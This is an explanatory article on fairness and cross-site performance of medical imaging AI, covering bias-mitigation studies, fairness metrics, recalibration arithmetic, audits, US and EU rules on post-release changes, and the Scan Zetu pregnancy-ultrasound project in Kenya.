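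With a large training set of more than 3,000 mammograms with masses, synthetic images raised the score from 80.6% to 81.1% at best, which could easily be chance. When the researchers removed the real images of extremely dense breasts from training, synthetic ones raised the score from 79.7% to 80.9%, which was also not a significant gain. With a small training set of 107 mammograms, one set of synthetic images raised the score from 44.6% to 48.8%, but a mixture of images from all the generators lowered it to 39.7%.

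Synthetic images therefore helped most when real ones were scarce, and unsuitable ones made the results worse. These scores also cover only dense breasts, so they don't show whether the gap between groups narrowed. It would narrow only if the tool improved more on dense breasts than on fatty ones. Training may not be able to remove the whole gap, because a mammogram of a dense breast may not show the tumour, and an additional type of scan might help these women more than a fairer algorithm.

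### Whether corrections work

Later results are mixed. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison of ten methods for reducing bias on nine medical datasets, in which none was significantly better than ordinary training. In 2026, *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* examined corrections to the software that turns raw scanner data into images. One correction reduced bias between the sexes by a median of 16.5%, but the benefit varied with the disease and the patient attribute.

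A recent follow-up to the heart study had encouraging results. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained software on a severely imbalanced set of 4,221 White people and 15 Black people. Showing the software the 15 Black people's scans more often during training significantly improved its results for Black subjects without significantly worsening them for White subjects.

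Earlier work had suggested that the software was partly learning from differences outside the heart, so the researchers also cropped the scans around it. This improved the results for both groups and reduced the gap between them, and combining the two methods reduced it further. Lee and colleagues think standard corrections often fail because developers apply them without knowing the cause of the bias. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since simple oversampling worked too. The imbalance in this study was also extreme, which left more room for improvement than most developers will have.

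The researchers found no statistically significant bias among 84 patients from a London hospital. The sample is small, and whether a tool stays fair at new sites is a separate question.

### Objections to equality as a target

A tool often cannot satisfy every metric at once. Suppose again that 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. A tool that finds 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy in both groups satisfies equalised odds. Among 1,000 patients in group A, it flags 270 ill and 35 healthy patients, so 89% of its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 in group B, it flags 90 ill and 45 healthy patients, so 67% are correct. A doctor has good reason to trust the alarm less for patients in group B. If the developer makes the alarms equally reliable, the error rates will differ between the groups. Both metrics can be satisfied only in unusual cases, such as when the tool is perfect.

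Matos and colleagues call equalised odds, a popular metric, "inadvisable" because it is unclear how to combine its two error rates into one number. They prefer to see the rates separately. They also object to making equality the goal, since developers can reach it by making results worse for the better-served group, as with the cancelled flags above. They propose instead a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A minimum score of 85%, for example, would rule out the heart software trained on the small balanced dataset. But a minimum alone would allow a tool to serve one group far better than another, so developers should also report the gap.

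Their third complaint is that only one of the 62 metrics measures clinical benefit. It builds on net benefit, which counts the ill patients a tool finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

Net benefit = TPR × *p* − FPR × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *w* depends on the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms to find one ill patient, so *w* is 1/9. In the worked example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is about 176 for group A and 136 for group B. Flagging people at random in group B would equalise the true positive rates but lower that group's net benefit to about 119. Cancelling flags in group A would also improve the fairness metric, but it would lower group A's net benefit to about 137 without helping group B.

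Net benefit is lower in groups with less disease, even if the tool is equally accurate for them. It is therefore better for comparing two versions of a tool within the same group than for comparing groups.

### Leaving the choice to developers

The FUTURE-AI guideline does not resolve these conflicts. Matos and colleagues write that FUTURE-AI and two similar guidelines treat fairness metrics "with caution and minimal specificity". Gary Collins, the last author of their review, also co-wrote the BMJ paper.

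Lekadir and colleagues reply in the BMJ that they chose not to prescribe techniques because medical applications differ too much for one method to suit them all, and because some recommendations have no standard yet. They say the team should choose a method based on the clinical use, the data and each method's strengths and weaknesses.

This is a good argument against imposing one metric on every tool, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary blood test call for different priorities. But leaving the choice open also lets a developer calculate several metrics and publish the one that makes the tool look best. The developer of the tool in the worked example could truthfully report a parity difference of −0.04, which is within the guideline's example range. Developers should choose the metric and the acceptable range before they see the results, and explain the choice in clinical terms.

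Developers should report any remaining bias in the technical documentation and in an information leaflet for patients and clinicians. A useful leaflet here would state that the tool missed 60 of 200 ill patients in group B and 20 of 200 in group A. A doctor who knows this can order another test for a patient in group B whom the tool has not flagged.

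## Making a tool work at other hospitals

The error rates in a tool's leaflet come from the places where its developer tested it. Another hospital may have older scanners, less experienced staff or patients who arrive at a later stage of illness, and the tool may make more mistakes there.

### Testing at several sites and at each one

Under Universality 3, Lekadir and colleagues want developers to test the tool on data they did not use for training, such as public image collections or records from another hospital. Clinical studies should follow at several sites, for example three in one country or five across two countries, unless the tool is intended for a single centre. These studies can reveal problems that tests on stored data cannot, such as a result that reaches the doctor after they have made the decision.

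Many researchers skip even the test on outside data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of tools that recognise which view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Only 27 of the studies (35%) tested the tool on data from a centre that had not contributed to training. Accuracy fell by a median of about six percentage points in these tests, and by about 12 points or more in a quarter of them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers from October 2026, still describes testing at several outside sites as the exception.

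The guideline also has a loophole, because its examples of external data include a new dataset from the same site. Developers can use new patients from the same hospital to check whether a model has merely memorised its training cases. But if they test only on such data, they learn little about how the model would perform at other hospitals, because the same staff examine the new patients with the same scanners.

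Universality 4 concerns the hospital's own patients, equipment and way of working. Lekadir and colleagues suggest testing the tool on data from a local registry, comparing it with local clinicians, and checking how long it takes to use and whether it fits the hospital's IT system. If performance drops, developers should recalibrate the tool and test it again.

The consortium disagreed over these two kinds of evaluation and was right to keep both. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cases at four hospitals and 65% at a fifth, and each hospital has the same number of cases. The average is 85%, which hides the poor result at the fifth hospital. A local test would reveal that result only if it were done at the fifth hospital.

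The experts dropped mandatory third-party evaluation because they considered it impractical where resources are limited, but local testing is expensive too. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, staff would need confirmed diagnoses for about 1,000 patients to find 100 cases. The clinics least able to afford this often differ most from the hospital where the developer built the tool.

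### Recalibrating a tool

Even a good tool can misestimate patients' risk at a new site if the disease is rarer or more common there. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients where the tool was developed and 10% at the new site, and the sites are otherwise the same. At both, a certain scan pattern appears in 20% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. A patient with the pattern then has a 50% chance of having the disease at the first site but about a 31% chance at the new one, so a tool that still reports 50% overstates the risk.

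| Per 1,000 patients | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Ill, with the pattern | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy, with the pattern | 40 | 45 |
| Risk for a patient with the pattern | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

The tool learned at the original site that the pattern means a 50% risk, so it overestimates the risk at the new one. The developer can correct this without counting patterns by converting probabilities into odds, which are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

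New odds = predicted odds × (disease odds at the new site ÷ disease odds at the original site)

- Predicted odds: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
- Disease odds at the original site: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- Disease odds at the new site: 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.111
- New odds: 1 × 0.111 / 0.25 ≈ 0.444
- New risk: 0.444 / (1 + 0.444) ≈ 31%

The same calculation turns a predicted risk of 80% into 64%, and 20% into 10%. This correction matters most when doctors act above a fixed risk. If they order a biopsy above 40%, relying on the uncorrected tool would lead them to order unnecessary biopsies for patients whose real risk is 31%. But the correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so it cannot help a tool that doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones well.

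The correction also fails when the sites differ in more than how common the disease is. Suppose the new site is a primary care clinic where patients come earlier in their illness, and only 10% of ill patients show the pattern. Then 10 ill and 45 healthy patients have it, so their real risk is 18%, and the corrected figure of 31% is still too high. A different scanner or a different definition of the disease can cause similar errors.

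A single correction for the whole site can also be unfair. If the disease still affects 20% of one ethnic group at the new hospital but is rarer in everyone else, the original 50% is still right for that group. Lowering it to 31% could lead doctors to miss the disease in these patients.

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six collections of chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 20.0% of the images from Boston, 38.6% of those from Stanford and 5.9% of those from Alicante in Spain. The patients' ages and the share of images taken from the front also differed.

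Collapsed lungs appeared in 4.7% of the images in one collection from Bethesda, Maryland, and 28.4% of those in another. The difference probably comes from how researchers selected the images, not from how many patients were ill. A hospital should therefore estimate how common a disease is from its own consecutive patients.

Lekadir and colleagues use "recalibration" more broadly, to include fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on local data. Fine-tuning can adapt a tool to a new scanner as well as to a new disease rate. But it needs more local cases than the odds correction, and it changes the model itself, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

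### Whether fairness carries over

A tool that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at the next. Yang and colleagues, whose last author is Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in 2024. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. Some models were trained in the ordinary way and others by one of five other methods, several of them designed to reduce bias. The researchers measured how much more often each model missed illness in one group than in another, then repeated the test on the other five X-ray collections.

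In Boston, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Several corrections narrowed such gaps with little loss of accuracy. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally also more accurate elsewhere, but the same did not hold for fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient attribute that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the link was positive but weak.

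One model was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, it wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy about equally often. At a new hospital in Boston, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Developers therefore cannot rely on choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal data revealed least about patients' demographic attributes had smaller gaps at new sites on average, which is useful to developers who don't yet have data from those sites. But only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so the researchers could test the racial fairness of models trained in Boston at only one outside site.

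Newer studies suggest that a tool's biases can carry over from one hospital to another. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a foundation model for chest X-rays on five datasets from different countries. The model consistently missed illness more often in groups such as women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than they were for radiologists. A bias found at one hospital is therefore a good reason to look for it at others, even though a finding of fairness is only weak evidence that the tool will be fair elsewhere.

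Retraining a tool on local data may not remove the bias either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, also from 2025, tested an existing model for predicting prolonged opioid use in the US veterans' health system. Retraining improved the model's overall accuracy, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients who had taken opioids before and those with severe additional illnesses.

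This exposes a weakness in Universality 4. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that a tool "perform well on the local populations", but they do not call for separate results for each subgroup at this stage. A hospital could fine-tune a tool, see its average performance improve and start using it while the gap between groups remains. Repeating the Fairness 3 test at each new site would be safer, at least for groups with enough patients.

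### Auditing a tool in use

A tool can also become less accurate at a hospital where it once worked well. Lekadir and colleagues recommend auditing tools periodically on newly collected local data, for example once or twice a year. They place this advice under Traceability, but it also supports Fairness and Universality.

The auditors should look for data drift, a change in the information the tool receives, such as when a hospital starts using a new scanner. They should also look for concept drift, a change in what that information predicts. For instance, if a new vaccine makes a disease milder, the same symptoms may no longer predict a stay in intensive care. Finally, the auditors should check for new biases and for changes in how clinicians make decisions with the tool.

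An average can hide a new bias. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cases in every group, and one group accounts for a tenth of all cases. If the rate for that group drops to 60%, the overall rate falls only to 87%, and a hospital might dismiss that drop as chance.

The tool can also distort an audit by influencing patients' care. If it warns that a patient will deteriorate and early treatment prevents this, the warning looks like a false alarm. Patients it does not flag may never be tested further, so the cases it misses remain unknown. Auditors need confirmed diagnoses for at least a sample of these patients. Lekadir and colleagues suggest that an internal team or an outside company could carry out audits, but acknowledge that it is still unclear who should do so and who should answer for errors.

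### Changing a tool after release

An audit is of little use if nobody is allowed to fix the tool afterwards. In the BMJ, Lekadir and colleagues complain that "current regulations prevent post release modifications" because any change would invalidate the manufacturer's original validation. They want future rules to allow local adaptations within limits set in advance.

This was already out of date for the United States when the paper appeared. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance covers changes that differ between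 clinical sites, which is close to what Lekadir and colleagues requested. But the manufacturer must have planned the change, so a hospital that discovers an unexpected bias may still have to wait for a new review.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a change that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment does not count as a "substantial modification" and so does not require a new assessment. The EU's separate rules on medical devices still apply, and they may require an outside body to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk tool on its own can take on the provider's legal duties, so it has a reason to involve the manufacturer in any fine-tuning.

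These rules permit planned updates but do not guarantee that anyone tests the tool at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the manufacturer's own assessment.

Lekadir and colleagues are also too broad in stating that the AI Act classifies all AI tools in healthcare as high risk. Under Article 6, an AI medical device is high risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment. This covers much diagnostic software, but not the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves. The Act also lists some other uses as high risk, including the triage of emergency patients. A tool that only schedules routine appointments would normally be in neither category. The distinction matters for Fairness because the Act's exception allowing the use of sensitive data to correct bias applies to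 high-risk systems.

### Scan Zetu

Lekadir's project in rural Kenya shows how hard it is to judge a tool from its use alone. *The mathematician who uses AI to save mothers and babies in Africa* (Sáez, 2026) describes a system for checking pregnancies where specialists are scarce. Nurses and midwives with little ultrasound training make simplified scans with cheap portable devices, and the AI helps interpret the images and detect possible complications.

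Lekadir's group had already studied this problem. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2022), with Lekadir as last author, examined how such models transfer to five African countries.

The project follows the guideline's advice to involve the people a tool will serve. According to Ioan (2026), in *Karim Lekadir, reconegut als ERC Public Engagement with Research Awards 2026*, the team worked with pregnant women and those who influence their decisions about care, through community meetings (*barazas*) and talks with religious leaders. Local people renamed the project Scan Zetu, "our scan". In September 2026 the project won one of eight public engagement awards from the European Research Council, chosen from 110 entries. The award recognises the team's work with these communities, not the tool's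 accuracy.

Sáez reports that by November 2026, three clinics had used Scan Zetu to examine more than 1,000 women and had detected treatable complications in more than 300 of them. These numbers are encouraging for places with few specialists, but they do not include the complications the tool missed. If it correctly identified 300, its true positive rate would be 91% if it missed 30 and 67% if it missed 150. The numbers also do not show how many women received a false alarm, or how many of the 300 complications the nurses would have found without AI.

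The counts can't be used to judge fairness either, because they combine all the women and all three clinics. In the review of fetal ultrasound studies, 11 studies checked for differences between groups of mothers. Five of these found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points, by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Scan Zetu could have similar gaps.

Lekadir told Sáez that the team designs its projects with citizens so that the algorithms learn from unbiased data. According to Sáez, the goal of Lekadir's work on heart failure and breast cancer in Europe is AI that works equally well for everyone, regardless of sex, age or origin. Working with communities can make the data more representative, but only separate results for each group can show whether a tool meets that goal.

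Neither article cites a published evaluation of Scan Zetu. *Tanya Akumu Academic CV* lists a related paper, under review in 2025, on AI that interprets obstetric ultrasound. Akumu is one of Lekadir's doctoral students.

Another team has shown that comparing sites is feasible in Kenya. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a test of a model that estimates how far a pregnancy has progressed, with 192 participants in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi. The researchers had adapted the model using only Chicago data, so the Nairobi results showed whether it worked elsewhere. For Scan Zetu, specialists could rescan a random sample of women at each clinic, including those in whom the tool found nothing wrong, and count the complications it had missed.
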